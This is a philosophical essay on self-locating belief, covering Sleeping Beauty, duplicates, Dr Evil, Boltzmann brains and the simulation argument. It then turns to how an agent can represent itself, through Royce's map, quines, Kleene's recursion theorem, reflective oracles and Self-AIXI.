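Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot settle what Beauty ought to think. On Sunday she is certain that it is Sunday, so she gives zero credence to "It is Monday" and "It is Tuesday", and updating cannot raise a credence from zero. Everyone who keeps track of time has the same problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if Perry's professor is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon, he must give up that certainty half an hour later, but the rule does not allow him to. Jeffrey's more flexible version of the rule, designed for uncertain evidence, also fails.

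The entry reports a general consensus that the rule needs amending. The proposals resemble the accounts of communication between speakers, with an earlier self as the speaker and a later self as the hearer:

- On a recentring rule, Wednesday's credence in "It is raining today" becomes Thursday's credence in "It rained yesterday".
- On a decentring rule, the later self inherits credences in claims without a centre, such as "It rains on Wednesday".
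- On a restriction rule, the agent carries forward only those beliefs that both selves are certain have not changed in truth value.

Beauty's case is hard for a recentring rule because she does not know how many days have passed, so she cannot tell whether Sunday's "tomorrow" is now "today" or "yesterday". A decentring rule carries over her credence of 1/2 in heads, since "The coin lands heads" is uncentred. Titelbaum, who developed the restriction approach, concludes that she should lower that credence.

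Elga accepts that his view has an unusual consequence. Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 although she has learned nothing new about the world and her mind is unimpaired, since she takes the drug only later. On Sunday she could foresee this change, yet she was right not to make it in advance. He attributes the change to her position in time, which used to be irrelevant to the coin and has become relevant. Her credence in heads is now a weighted average of 1/2, if it is Monday, and 0, if it is Tuesday. Milano disagrees that the case calls for anything so unusual, and claims to solve the problem within standard Bayesian reasoning by extending conditionalisation to centred propositions. She does not use the indifference principle, which she considers incompatible with that reasoning.

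### Adlam's case against pure self-locating credences

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that these disputes often conflate two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose you wake without an alarm and do not know whether it is seven or eight. Adlam calls this uncertainty superficially self-locating, because you woke at only one time in each possible world, so the two answers belong to different worlds. A biological process determined when you woke, and an outside observer such as a doctor could assign the same probabilities.

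Uncertainty is purely self-locating when all the candidate positions belong to the same world. Suppose researchers make two copies of a woman, then dye the left copy's hair blue and the right copy's hair green. Neither copy has seen her own hair. An outsider who knows all the facts about both copies has no uncertainty left, but each copy can still wonder which one she is. Now suppose exactly one of the dyes stings the eyes. If the woman with sore eyes does not know which dye stings, her uncertainty is only superficially self-locating, because "The woman with sore eyes has blue hair" is an ordinary claim about the world.

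Adlam holds that rationality requires only that pure self-locating credences be consistent. Part of her argument concerns the purpose of indifference principles, which assign equal credence to each possibility. Such a principle gives rolling a one a probability of 1/6 if we divide the results into six faces, but 1/2 if we divide them into "one" and "not one". We prefer the six faces because the die and the way we throw it are symmetrical, and we would change our minds if the die turned out to be weighted. With duplicates, no process selects which one a person is, so there are no symmetries of selection to guess at or test. We could give each copy equal credence, but we could also give each copy credence in proportion to its mass. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) finds the same problem of justifying one distribution over others wherever philosophers use self-locating probabilities.

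Builes has defended a version of the indifference principle by pointing out that it states which possibilities should get equal credence. Adlam answers that we could equally well adopt a "Die Principle" on which all faces of all dice are equally likely. That principle would also be definite, but wrong about weighted dice.

She argues further that bets cannot supply the missing reason. Researchers randomly assign the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 to five copies, who then sleep for a year while machines feed each in proportion to her number. On waking, each bets on her own number, and since they are all in the same state of mind, they all bet the same way. If they want as many copies as possible to win, they should bet on 1, because two of them will be right. But if they care more about heavier copies, they may do better to bet on 10. Once they have decided how much each copy's winnings matter,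 their "credences" follow without any investigation, whereas a gambler who has decided what she wants from a coin toss still has to find out whether the coin is fair.

If the surveyor has a copy in every room, three copies see red on the three-red plan and six on the six-red plan. A copy who sees red and treats herself as a random one of the eight will assign 1/3 to the three-red plan and 2/3 to the six-red plan, as the surveyor did when the porter carried her. On Adlam's view, the copy's credence in each plan should stay at 1/2. She already knew that some copies would see red on either plan, so when she finds that she is one of them, she learns only about her position. For the same reason, Adlam favours the double halver's answer to Sleeping Beauty.

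The view becomes less attractive with larger numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and the plan has either one red room or 999. Most people would take seeing red as strong evidence for the plan with 999, but on Adlam's view the copy has no reason to. Adlam accepts a similar result in physics, where she argues that pure self-locating credences cannot help to confirm the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory. Her argument needs a reply from anyone who wants observations to count for or against a theory in which every possible observation is made somewhere.

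Azhar and colleagues offer a modest principle that treats equal credence as the default when no reason favours any copy. Adlam can accept this as a description of what comes naturally to us, but she objects to drawing substantive scientific conclusions from it, and they intend to use it to assess cosmological theories. The dispute therefore matters less for the surveyor choosing a door than for a scientist inferring what the universe is like.

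### Gao on the primitive "I"

Gao (2018), in *Perspective Reasoning and the Solution to the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, rejects the question of what probability to assign to being a particular observer. He imagines waking as one of a trillion clones in identical rooms and reading a question on the wall about whether he knows which one is him. In one sense he obviously does, since he can point to himself and say "This is me," but in another he does not, because he cannot give an outsider any description that picks him out. Gao concludes that "I" is a primitive starting point in first-person reasoning, while a class of similar observers can be defined only from a third-person perspective. He therefore considers "the probability that I am clone 7" invalid because it mixes the two perspectives.

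He contrasts his view with two popular assumptions that treat "I" as a random sample. Suppose aliens toss a fair coin and create clones in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands heads, but only in rooms 1 to 10 if tails. You wake as a clone and then learn that you are in room 7.

- The self-sampling assumption treats you as a random member of the observers who actually exist. Your credence in heads is 1/2 on waking and falls to about 1% when you learn your room number, because tails made a low number much more likely.
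- The self-indication assumption treats you as a random member of all the observers who might have existed. Your credence in heads is about 99% on waking, because heads creates more clones, and falls to 1/2 when you learn your room number.

Gao keeps the credence at 1/2 throughout. A clone in room 7 exists however the coin lands, and anyone reasoning in the first person must find "I exist" to be true.

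Defenders of this approach also appeal to frequencies. Suppose that each night aliens toss a fair coin, and if it lands tails they split you down the middle and make each half into a whole person, leaving a left copy and a right copy. Whichever copy you are, you go through the procedure again the next night. The defenders say that over many nights you will experience about as many heads as tails, but that the proportion of splits in which you are the left copy need not settle at any particular value.

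A critic can object that this frequency depends on whose experience we count. After ten nights there will be about 58 people on average. If we repeated the whole series many times and pooled everyone's memories at the end, only a third of the remembered tosses would be heads, because each tails adds a person who remembers it. To get one half, we have to follow a single line of descent and ignore how many others there are. Gao's defenders think first-person reasoning requires this, but someone who doubts their starting point will not accept the frequency as neutral evidence for it.

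The view also allows people to disagree after sharing everything they know. Suppose one night results in one person if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. Each person is put in a separate room, out of two, and a friend enters one of the rooms at random. If she finds you there, her credence in heads should be 1/3, because one room is empty after heads and neither is after tails. Your credence stays at 1/2, because you had an even chance of meeting her however the coin landed. Gao accepts such disagreements because the friend learns nothing she can use from being told "It is *me* you are meeting."

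Denying that there are probabilities for where one is makes it hard to say what a copy should do. Suppose 1,000 clones are each in a room, and the way out is through the left door in 999 rooms and through the right door in one. If a clone can't assign probabilities to which room she is in, she has no obvious reason to try the left door for her own sake. Defenders of the view reply that the left door is the best policy for the clones as a group. That seems true, but it gives no guidance to a clone who cares only about herself and still has to pick a door.

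### Testing the number

Someone who finds a self-locating probability in a world-model can ask what process put the agent in its position and what frequency would show the number to be wrong. Both questions have answers in the case of the porter's die, and both Adlam and Gao can accept the calculation of 1/3 and 2/3 there.

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a random process determines how the coin lands, but no process selects whether Beauty's current awakening is the Monday or the Tuesday one if the coin landed tails. Her probability of heads can also be compared with two frequencies, one counted per awakening and the other per experiment. A model that gives "the probability of heads" without specifying which frequency applies is incomplete, and anyone who uses the figure to set a price may lose money.

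For the eight copies, no process selects a position, and there is no frequency that all sides would accept. A builder can still use 1/8, but should record it as an assumption and test whether other weights change the recommended door. The assumption does no harm if the same door is best under any reasonable set of weights, but if raising one copy's weight from 1/8 to 1/4 changes the recommendation, then the recommendation depends on a number that nobody can check.

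Sometimes the builder can supply the missing process. If the porter draws lots for the eight copies while they are still asleep and moves each to the room drawn for her, every copy has a 1/8 chance of ending up in each room. Each copy can then use 1/8 for each room, whatever credence she gave to being the one built in room 3, and even if she refused to assign one.

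## Whether uncertainty about one's place leads to scepticism

A copy of the surveyor who does not know her room number is still right about almost everything else. Now suppose that only one of the eight copies woke in the real corridor, and the technicians put the other seven in laboratory replicas where the doors open onto painted walls. A copy who knows this has no doubts about what the world contains, but she has to ask whether she is one of the seven being deceived.

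In his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes imagined that a demon might be deceiving him about everything, so that there was no earth or sky and most of his beliefs about the world were false. The copy's doubt is different because it concerns only her beliefs about her own place in the world.

We can reasonably give the demon very little credence, because Elga's indifference principle compares only positions within one world and so leaves us free to find a world with a demon improbable. But the real corridor and the seven replicas are in the same world, and a copy knows that the replicas exist, even if she finds them far-fetched. Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, follows Builes in noting that a virtue such as simplicity cannot favour one position over another here, since the same facts about the world hold in both possibilities.

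Elga illustrates the second kind of doubt with a story from Hartry Field. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that their experiences all come from a program labelled "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If 50 of the brains are in states he could not tell from his own, then by the indifference principle his credence that he is one of them should be 50/51.

### Dr Evil and his duplicate

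Dr Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, preparing to destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never misleads anyone. The Force has built a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the message too. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well, and otherwise it will torture him.

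Elga argues that Dr Evil cannot remain certain of who he is after reading the message. Dr Evil remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, but so does Dup, so his memories help him no more than O'Leary's did in the car boot. He might have planned to ignore such a threat because he does not care what happens to duplicates, but that plan depended on his knowing who he is.

With one perfect duplicate, Dr Evil should have a credence of 1/2 that he is Dup. With *n* duplicates, *n* of the *n* + 1 positions belong to duplicates, so his credence that he is a duplicate should be *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 9/10 for nine duplicates. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should surrender rather than risk torture.

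If this conclusion is right, Dr Evil could have protected himself in advance by installing 300 brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and each facing torture if it surrendered. On reading the message, he would assign a probability of 300/302 to being one of those brains and only 1/302 to being Dup, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr Evil with millions. Elga admits he is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race".

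### Weatherson's objections and the externalist reply

Weatherson would let Dr Evil's credence that he is Dup be a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8. His credence that he is Dr Evil can have the same range, so he can treat the two possibilities alike without giving each exactly 1/2. This is a better objection to Elga's figure than to Dr Evil's doubt about who he is, because with that range of credence he still cannot be sure that he is Dr Evil.

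Weatherson also shows that indifference causes problems when there are infinitely many duplicates. In his example, Dr Evil has made infinitely many copies of a woman called Morgan and wipes each copy's memory every fifty years, forever. Each copy has a hidden number on her left leg for which copy she is, and another on her right leg for how many times he has wiped her memory. Both series start at 0.

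- If she learned that the left number was 57, only 58 possible right numbers would be no greater than it, and infinitely many would be greater. By indifference, her credence that the right number is greater would be 1.
- If she learned that the right number was 68, only 68 possible left numbers would be smaller. Her credence that the left number is at least as great would be 1.

She therefore knows in advance that looking at one leg would lead her to one conclusion and looking at the other would lead her to the opposite. The standard rules of probability exclude such cases through countable additivity, the principle that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities, listed one by one, must add up to the probability that one of them is true. An even distribution breaks this rule, since each position gets zero and the zeros do not add up to 1. Some probability theorists, including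 Bruno de Finetti, reject countable additivity for this reason, and Weatherson accepts that his argument is not conclusive.

Externalists about evidence have a more direct reply to Elga. They hold that a person's evidence depends partly on how that person is connected to the surroundings, not only on how things seem from the inside. In Timothy Williamson's version, our evidence is what we know. An externalist can say that Dr Evil knows he is on the moon, while Dup has only a false belief that he himself is there, so Dr Evil's evidence rules out his being Dup. Weatherson notes that using this against Elga without further argument would beg the question, since Elga rejects such theories. Dr Evil also can't use the reply to check that he isn't Dup, because Dup would rely on it just as confidently.

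### Boltzmann brains

In a universe that lasts long enough, particles will occasionally come together by chance to form a conscious brain, with apparent memories of a life that never happened. Philosophers and physicists call this a Boltzmann brain. Maggiani's *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains* explains why the leading cosmological model, ΛCDM, seems to predict them. If the model holds forever, the universe keeps expanding and approaches a temperature slightly above absolute zero, so random fluctuations never stop. The physicist Sean Carroll estimates that a single brain would take an average of 10^(10^66) years to appear, but an eternal universe has time for any number of them.

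Suppose a theory implies a million Boltzmann brains for each ordinary observer with the same apparent memories. Given the theory, the indifference principle sets the surveyor's credence that she is one of the brains at

1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,001 ≈ 0.999999.

If her credence in the theory is 0.6, her overall credence that she is a Boltzmann brain is at least about 0.6. She can't rule this out by waiting a minute, even though most of these brains fall apart almost at once, because a theory that predicts enough of them also predicts many that seem to remember having waited.

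This argument depends on more than physics. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) points out that a cosmological theory can estimate how many observers of each kind there are, but the step from those numbers to a credence is a separate assumption. Adlam rejects that step here, as she does for the copies. *Realism about the external world* (2026), an adversarial collaboration, includes a proposal that the surveyor is simply her present state, rather than an ordinary observer or a Boltzmann brain, and that she should instead ask what she will learn next.

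Externalism gives only partial protection against scepticism. A lone brain in the void has never had contact with a table, so an externalist can say that its evidence is much poorer than ours. But Maggiani notes that the same universe would also contain whole solar systems formed by chance. Their inhabitants would interact with tables as we do but be wrong about the distant past. An externalist might therefore be able to defend our knowledge of tables but not of cosmology.

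### The charge of cognitive instability

The surveyor believes in Boltzmann brains only because of what she seems to have learned from telescopes and physicists. But if she is a Boltzmann brain, no physicist ever told her anything. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, compares her to someone who is sure that it is 8:17 because a clock shows that time, even after learning that the clock shows random times. But if she decides that she is an ordinary observer, she should trust the physicists, accept the theory and, by indifference, conclude that she is a Boltzmann brain. Carroll calls this predicament cognitive instability.

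Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, object that the argument for Boltzmann brains uses evidence selectively. Laws of nature relate what happens at different times, so we can discover them only by relying on records of the past. The argument relies on these laws but disregards the records. Rovelli and Wolpert compare this to convicting Bob of murder from one video when a second shows a robber firing Bob's gun.

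None of this shows that the theory is false. A clock showing random times will sometimes be right. Rovelli and Wolpert say that the Boltzmann brain hypothesis might be true even though the standard argument for it contradicts itself. Carroll recommends giving any cognitively unstable theory a starting credence of zero, or close to it. Maggiani reports an objection to this rule from an earlier draft of Elga's paper. Suppose we plan to build sensors that will create vast numbers of deceived observers if a nuclear war begins. Under Carroll's rule, we should be almost certain that deceived observers will never outnumber the rest, so we would have to expect either that something will mysteriously stop us from building the sensors or that building them will prevent nuclear war.

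### Whether anyone could believe the theory

The charge might instead show that nobody could reasonably believe she was a Boltzmann brain. Elga tests this idea with a simpler case. You swallow a pill from what you think is an aspirin bottle, then read the label, which describes Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If you took Labelscramble, you cannot trust your reading of the label, but if you did not, you apparently should trust the label and conclude that you did take it.

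The puzzle disappears once we ask how probable it was that you would seem to see this label:

- If you were certain beforehand that only Labelscramble could make you see it, you should be certain that you took the drug. Your reason is that you would not otherwise have had this experience, and it does not depend on your being able to read labels.
- If twenty different mishaps were equally likely to produce the experience, you should be confident that something odd has happened, but give each mishap only about 1/20.
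- If the drug makes people see 100 random characters, it would almost never produce readable text. Seeing a readable label is then strong evidence that you did *not* take it.

Elga thinks that the Boltzmann case may resemble the last of these. An ordinary life produces fairly coherent experiences, whereas a random brain could have any jumble of sensations. Suppose the surveyor's evidence had a probability of one in a million if she is an ordinary human in a small universe without Boltzmann brains. This figure allows for how rarely such a universe would produce misleading evidence of a large one. Suppose also that the evidence had a probability of one in a billion if she is a Boltzmann brain in a large universe. It then favours the small universe by a thousand to one. If the two hypotheses started out equally probable and had no rivals, she should be about 99.9% confident that she is human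 and that the universe is small.

This calculation keeps the indifference principle and gives up the cosmological theory, whereas Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, keep the theory and give up the principle. They start from a low credence in being a Boltzmann brain, on the assumption that philosophers have already answered traditional scepticism. If the surveyor starts with odds of 100 to 1 against being a Boltzmann brain, the odds would become even only if her evidence were 100 times more probable for a Boltzmann brain than for an ordinary observer. Her evidence is in fact less probable for a Boltzmann brain, so the odds against being one increase. She can therefore accept that the universe contains countless Boltzmann brains and remain confident that she is not one of them.

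The evidence supports the theory, and the theory supports her being a Boltzmann brain, but the evidence does not support her being one. This is possible because evidential support does not always pass along a chain. On a roulette wheel, for example, learning that the ball landed on 1 or 2 makes "2 or 3" more probable, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 makes "3 or 4" more probable, but learning that it landed on 1 or 2 rules out "3 or 4".

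We can see what each side has to give up by writing T for the theory and B for "I am a Boltzmann brain". Given all the surveyor's evidence,

P(B) ≥ P(B | T) × P(T).

With a million brains per observer, indifference makes P(B | T) about 0.999999. If she wants P(B) to be no higher than 0.01, P(T) can be at most about 0.01. She therefore cannot combine indifference, confidence in the theory and confidence that she is an ordinary observer. The instability charge does not determine which of them she should give up. I think it is a good reason to distrust an argument that concludes B, but refuting the indifference step would take a separate argument.

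Dogramaci and Schoenfield try to do so, partly by arguing that indifference would prevent even a perfectly reliable observer from being confident in such a theory. Pittard replies that their case rests on subtle confusions. Elga's result is also provisional, because his model assumes a rule close to the self-sampling assumption. Maggiani notes that the self-indication assumption would instead strongly favour universes full of Boltzmann brains. Under that rule, a medieval peasant looking at an oddly shaped cloud would already have strong evidence for such universes. Maggiani takes this as a reason to set the rule aside.

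A different sceptical worry remains. Pittard argues that when the evidence seems to support a theory that would undermine that evidence, we have reason to suspect that we are wrong about it in some other way, perhaps because the whole of science is a hoax or because we are insane. Maggiani suggests a more mundane explanation, that ΛCDM works well over the periods we can study but fails over the immense ones that Boltzmann brains require. For example, the present state of empty space might decay before Boltzmann brains could form. He concedes that we still need a low starting credence in all the Boltzmann theories taken together, and that justifying it is part of the traditional task of answering the sceptic.

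### The simulation argument

Nick Bostrom's simulation argument (2003) also derives a credence about oneself from a count of observers. If advanced civilisations run enough detailed simulations of people like us, and such simulations are conscious, most people with experiences like ours are simulated. If there are 99 simulated people for each original person, indifference gives a credence of 99/100 to being simulated. Bostrom concludes that one of three things is true: almost no civilisation reaches the necessary stage, almost none that reach it are interested in running such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one.

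The simulation argument is open to the same objections to indifference, and it can also undermine its own evidence. We estimate what computers could do from the physics around us, which would itself be simulated if the conclusion were true. The problem is less severe than it is for Boltzmann brains, whose apparent evidence arises from random fluctuations, because simulators might have copied the physics of their own world.

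### Putnam's brain in a vat

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam argued that one sceptical hypothesis is false whenever anyone thinks it. He imagined that all conscious creatures had always been brains in a vat, tended by machines that came about by chance. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A word refers to a thing only if the speaker has a suitable causal connection to that kind of thing. An ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill has not drawn him.
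2. A brain that had always been in a vat would have had no such connection to real vats. Its word "vat" would refer to something else, such as features of the signals it receives.
3. When this brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its thought is therefore not about real vats. The brain is not the thing its words describe, so the thought is false.
4. If I am not a brain in a vat, the thought is false when I think it too.

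Putnam's argument does not help someone whose brain went into a vat last week, because she learned her words outside it. Field's maintenance man might be in that position. It is also hard to use the argument to rule out being Dup, since the Force copied him from a man who had learned the word "moon" in the usual way, and Dup may have inherited its meaning. A Boltzmann brain in empty space has no causal connection to anything its words seem to describe, so on Putnam's premise it could not think that it was a Boltzmann brain. But the surveyor can use this result only if she is already sure that her words refer to what she thinks they do. She could also restate her doubt without the word "vat", by wondering whether her words refer to things quite different from what she supposes.

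### When a doubt defeats itself

An agent can test a doubt about its own place by asking, for each belief that led to the doubt, whether it would still have grounds for that belief if it were the deceived one. Dr Evil's doubt passes this test. The message is true, and Dup has read it too. His memories are a reliable record of what happened to Dr Evil, whether he is Dr Evil or Dup. The Boltzmann doubt fails the test if it rests on the testimony of physicists, because a Boltzmann brain would have no such testimony.

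Failing the test does not prove that the agent is where it thought it was. The agent should go back to the credences it had before the evidence arrived and ask how probable that evidence was under each hypothesis, including the hypothesis that its model is wrong.

Suppose a copy of the surveyor finds a typed note on the wall: "Seven of the eight rooms are replicas, and this note hangs in all of them." If she trusts whoever wrote it, her doubt is stable, because she would have the same grounds for it in any of the rooms. Now suppose the note reads, "In the seven replicas, a machine has typed a note at random." A machine typing at random would almost never produce a readable sentence, so if she can read this one, she is probably in the real corridor, unless somebody made the note up.

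## How much of itself an agent can represent

Besides knowing where it is, an agent needs a self-model, the part of its world-model that describes the agent itself. No finite system can keep a full record of its own changing state in one of its parts. A surveyor who tries to draw herself holding the plan she is drawing faces a similar problem, because each plan must contain a smaller one and she eventually has to stop. Complete self-description is still possible in some cases. For example, a short computer program can print every character of its own text.

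### A map that contains itself

The American philosopher Josiah Royce imagined smoothing a piece of ground in England and drawing a perfect map of England on it. Because the map is now part of England, it has to show itself, and the map within the map has to show a still smaller one. In *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, Royce points out that an observer who found a last map in the series would know that the original map was imperfect.

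Suppose the surveyor tapes a plan 1 m long to the floor of a corridor 100 m long, with its left edge at the 30 m mark. A point *x* metres along the corridor then appears on the plan at 30 + *x*/100. The 50 m mark, for example, appears at 30.50 m. One point appears exactly where it is, and it solves

*x* = 30 + *x*/100,

which gives *x* = 30/0.99, or about 30.30 m. If the plan has a "You are here" mark, that is the place for it.

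Royce's contemporary Charles Peirce discussed the same kind of map in *Degenerate Thirdness*. He called this point "the map of itself" and compared it to pure self-consciousness, but added that it is only one point on a map and not a complete representation. It gives only the position of the plan, so the surveyor must also know that she is standing next to the plan to find her own position from it.

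The plan of the 100 m corridor is 1 m long, its image on the plan is 1 cm long, and the image of that image is 0.1 mm long. If the pen cannot draw anything smaller than 1 mm, the third plan disappears. Royce's perfect map therefore needs infinitely divisible space. He drew on the mathematician Richard Dedekind, who defined an infinite system as one whose members match one-to-one with the members of only part of it. The whole numbers match the even numbers this way (1 with 2, 2 with 4, and so on), but no finite collection matches only part of itself. At a resolution of 1 mm, the corridor has 100,000 positions along its length and the plan has 1,000, so each position on the plan has to stand for 100 in the corridor.

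The surveyor can include the plan more briefly by leaving its place blank and writing beside the gap, "This plan lies here, at a scale of 1:100, with its left edge at 30 m." That line determines every nested plan, including the copies of the line itself, although she has drawn none of them. Royce makes a similar point when he says that a single purpose, to map England within England, implies the endless series of maps.

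### The regress argument

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) turn the regress into an argument about agents with limited computing resources. They count an agent as aware of a process if it observes the process and has a predictive model of it.

1. Suppose that a process is aware of itself.
2. Its awareness is then part of the process.
3. It must therefore also be aware of its awareness, and aware of that, and so on without end.
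4. Every process uses at least some minimum amount of computation, so the series would need unlimited resources.
5. No agent has unlimited resources, so no process is aware of itself.

The paper concludes that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of. This follows at once if one of the agent's processes is unmonitored. Otherwise, the proof treats a connected group of processes that monitor one another as one larger process, which by the first result cannot be aware of itself. The paper describes its proof as a sketch.

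The third step is the weak one because it assumes that each level of awareness is a further process that needs its own resources, just as each nested plan takes more drawing. But the surveyor's single line covers every level at once. The argument is stronger for an agent whose processes never monitor one another in a circle. Such an agent has finitely many processes, so any chain of monitors has to end with a process that nothing monitors. Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether circles are possible.

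### A program that prints its own text

A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own text. The name honours the philosopher W. V. Quine, who studied indirect self-reference. Here is one in the programming language Python:

```
t = 't = %r; print(t %% t)'; print(t % t)
```

The characters between the quotation marks are a template, which the program stores under the name `t`. The last instruction, `print(t % t)`, fills in the template using the template itself:

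- Python replaces `%r` with the whole template in quotation marks.
- It turns `%%` into a single `%`.
- It prints the result, which starts with `t = `, continues with the quoted template and ends with `; print(t % t)`.

The output matches all 41 characters of the program. The template is only 21 characters long and contains a gap. The program uses the template both as the pattern and as the text that fills the gap, so the template doesn't have to contain a smaller copy of itself. A program that opened its own file and printed the contents would not count as a quine, because the file would be an input.

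This shows that a finite thing can contain a complete description of its own instructions, which the regress seemed to rule out. It does not refute everything Brcic and Yampolskiy say about awareness, because they require a model to be simpler than the process it describes, and a program's full text is not simpler than the program.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

Printing is only one use a program can make of its own text. In 1938, the American logician Stephen Kleene proved a general result, now known as his second recursion theorem. Number all the programs in some language, and write φ<sub>e</sub>(*y*) for what program *e* returns on input *y*. For every computable function *f* of two inputs, there is a program *e* such that, for every *y*,

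φ<sub>e</sub>(*y*) ≃ *f*(*e*, *y*).

The sign ≃ means that either both sides give the same result or neither gives a result. On the right-hand side, *f* receives the program *e* as data. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) therefore describes *f* as a "blueprint" for what a program should do with its own code.

The proof uses the same trick as the quine. Let *s*(*x*) be the program we get from *x* by fixing its first input as *x*, so given *y*, *s*(*x*) runs *x* on the inputs *x* and *y*. Let *b* be a program that takes *x* and *y* and computes *f*(*s*(*x*), *y*), and let *e* be *s*(*b*). Given *y*, *e* runs *b* on the inputs *b* and *y*, so it computes *f*(*s*(*b*), *y*), which is *f*(*e*, *y*).

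If *f* returns its first input, *e* is a quine. If *y* is a record of what an agent has observed, *f* can be any computable rule for choosing an action from the agent's source code and its observations, and the theorem guarantees that some agent follows this rule using its own actual source code. Demski and Garrabrant use the same technique to write an agent and its universe as two programs that refer to each other. The language needs no special instructions for self-reference. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) notes that the theorem covers even Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers with no built-in way to refer to themselves.

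Under a related version of the theorem, every computable way of transforming programs leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) stresses that the original and transformed programs share their behaviour, not their text. For example, if programs are numbered, some program *e* computes the same function as program *e* + 1, even though the two numbers differ.

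A program of this kind also gets its text from its designer, not by examining itself. This stored description is accurate as long as the machine runs the program as written. If a fault changes an instruction in memory but not the description, the agent will describe the original program instead of the altered one. Its self-description therefore still needs a bridge condition linking it to the machine that is running.

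### Rules and momentary states

An agent's state is everything that its memory and processor hold at one moment. Suppose a small robot stores 20 bits, and uses 12 of them to record the state it was in a moment ago. It has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible states, but the record can take only 2^12 = 4,096 forms. On average, then, each description has to cover

1,048,576 ÷ 4,096 = 256 states.

The designer can divide the states unevenly among the descriptions. She could assign one state each to 4,095 descriptions, but the last description would then have to cover the remaining 1,044,481 states.

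This argument assumes that the robot could have been in any of the million states. If it only steps through a fixed cycle of 4,096 states, 12 bits are enough to identify each one. But a learning agent's state usually depends on what it has seen, and 20 yes-or-no observations have 2^20 possible outcomes. The robot could write its whole state in an external notebook, but if we count the notebook as part of the robot, the larger system has more states than the notebook can distinguish.

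An agent cannot hold a model of its full momentary state, because a model of every detail would have to be as big as the agent. MIRI gives this kind of reason for its slogan that an agent cannot fit inside its own head. But an agent can hold a complete description of its rules. For example, a program of a few thousand characters can store its own full text while running on a machine with billions of bits of memory.

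Someone building a self-model can therefore include the rules in full, but has to choose which states will share a description. States that lead to the same action can safely share one. Suppose the robot's 12 bits record its position and battery level but not its motor temperature. If the robot stops whenever the motor overheats, it will sometimes stop and sometimes keep going in conditions that its self-model describes identically. An observer who sees this should suspect that the model uses one description for states that need separate ones.

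### Predicting oneself with a reflective oracle

An agent can have its own text without knowing what it will do. If it runs the text to find out, the run will never end, because the text includes the step of running itself. Agents that predict one another face the same difficulty. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates it with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs and each correctly predicts the other. If the first chooses heads, the second will choose tails, but the first would have foreseen that and chosen tails too. Whatever the two choose, one of them would have done better to switch.

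A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that avoids this problem by answering some questions at random. Programs can toss coins and consult the oracle, and they can ask it about programs that consult it in turn, including themselves. A question consists of a program *M*, which must finish and return 0 or 1, and a number *p*. The oracle then answers as follows:

- If the probability that *M* returns 1 is greater than *p*, it answers 1.
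- If that probability is less than *p*, it answers 0.
- If that probability equals *p*, it may answer at random.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will return 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then returns the opposite of the answer. Let *q* be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that the program returns 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If 1 − *q* were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1, so 1 − *q* would be 0. If 1 − *q* were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0, so 1 − *q* would be 1. The only consistent value is *q* = 1/2, so the oracle answers at random and the program returns 1 half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for every such question at once.

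An agent can also use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, and the agent values these at 1 and 0.75. It writes a program that returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.375, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. The oracle answers 0, so the agent takes action 0. The method is roundabout for a choice this simple, but it also works when the outcome depends on other agents who are consulting the oracle about this one.

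When several such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each chooses heads half the time. The agents don't need a separate category for "players", since each treats the others as part of its environment. The result depends on all the agents sharing one reflective oracle, because a game can have several equilibria and different oracles lead to different ones. For example, two people walking towards each other in a corridor can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. If they consulted different oracles, one might keep left while the other kept right, and they would collide even though each had a confident prediction.

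*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that have to learn how others behave. Realizability then means that each agent starts with some credence in the other players' actual strategies, which game theorists call a "grain of truth". This is hard to achieve because the best response to a collection of strategies often lies outside the collection. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable weighting of the class. If Bayesian players draw their hypotheses from this class and repeatedly play a game whose rules they know, their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium.

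### Self-AIXI

AIXI chooses each action by searching through everything it might do afterwards. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead predicts what it will do. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI keeps a weighted collection of candidate policies and updates the weights according to how well each policy predicts the agent's own actions. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted value.

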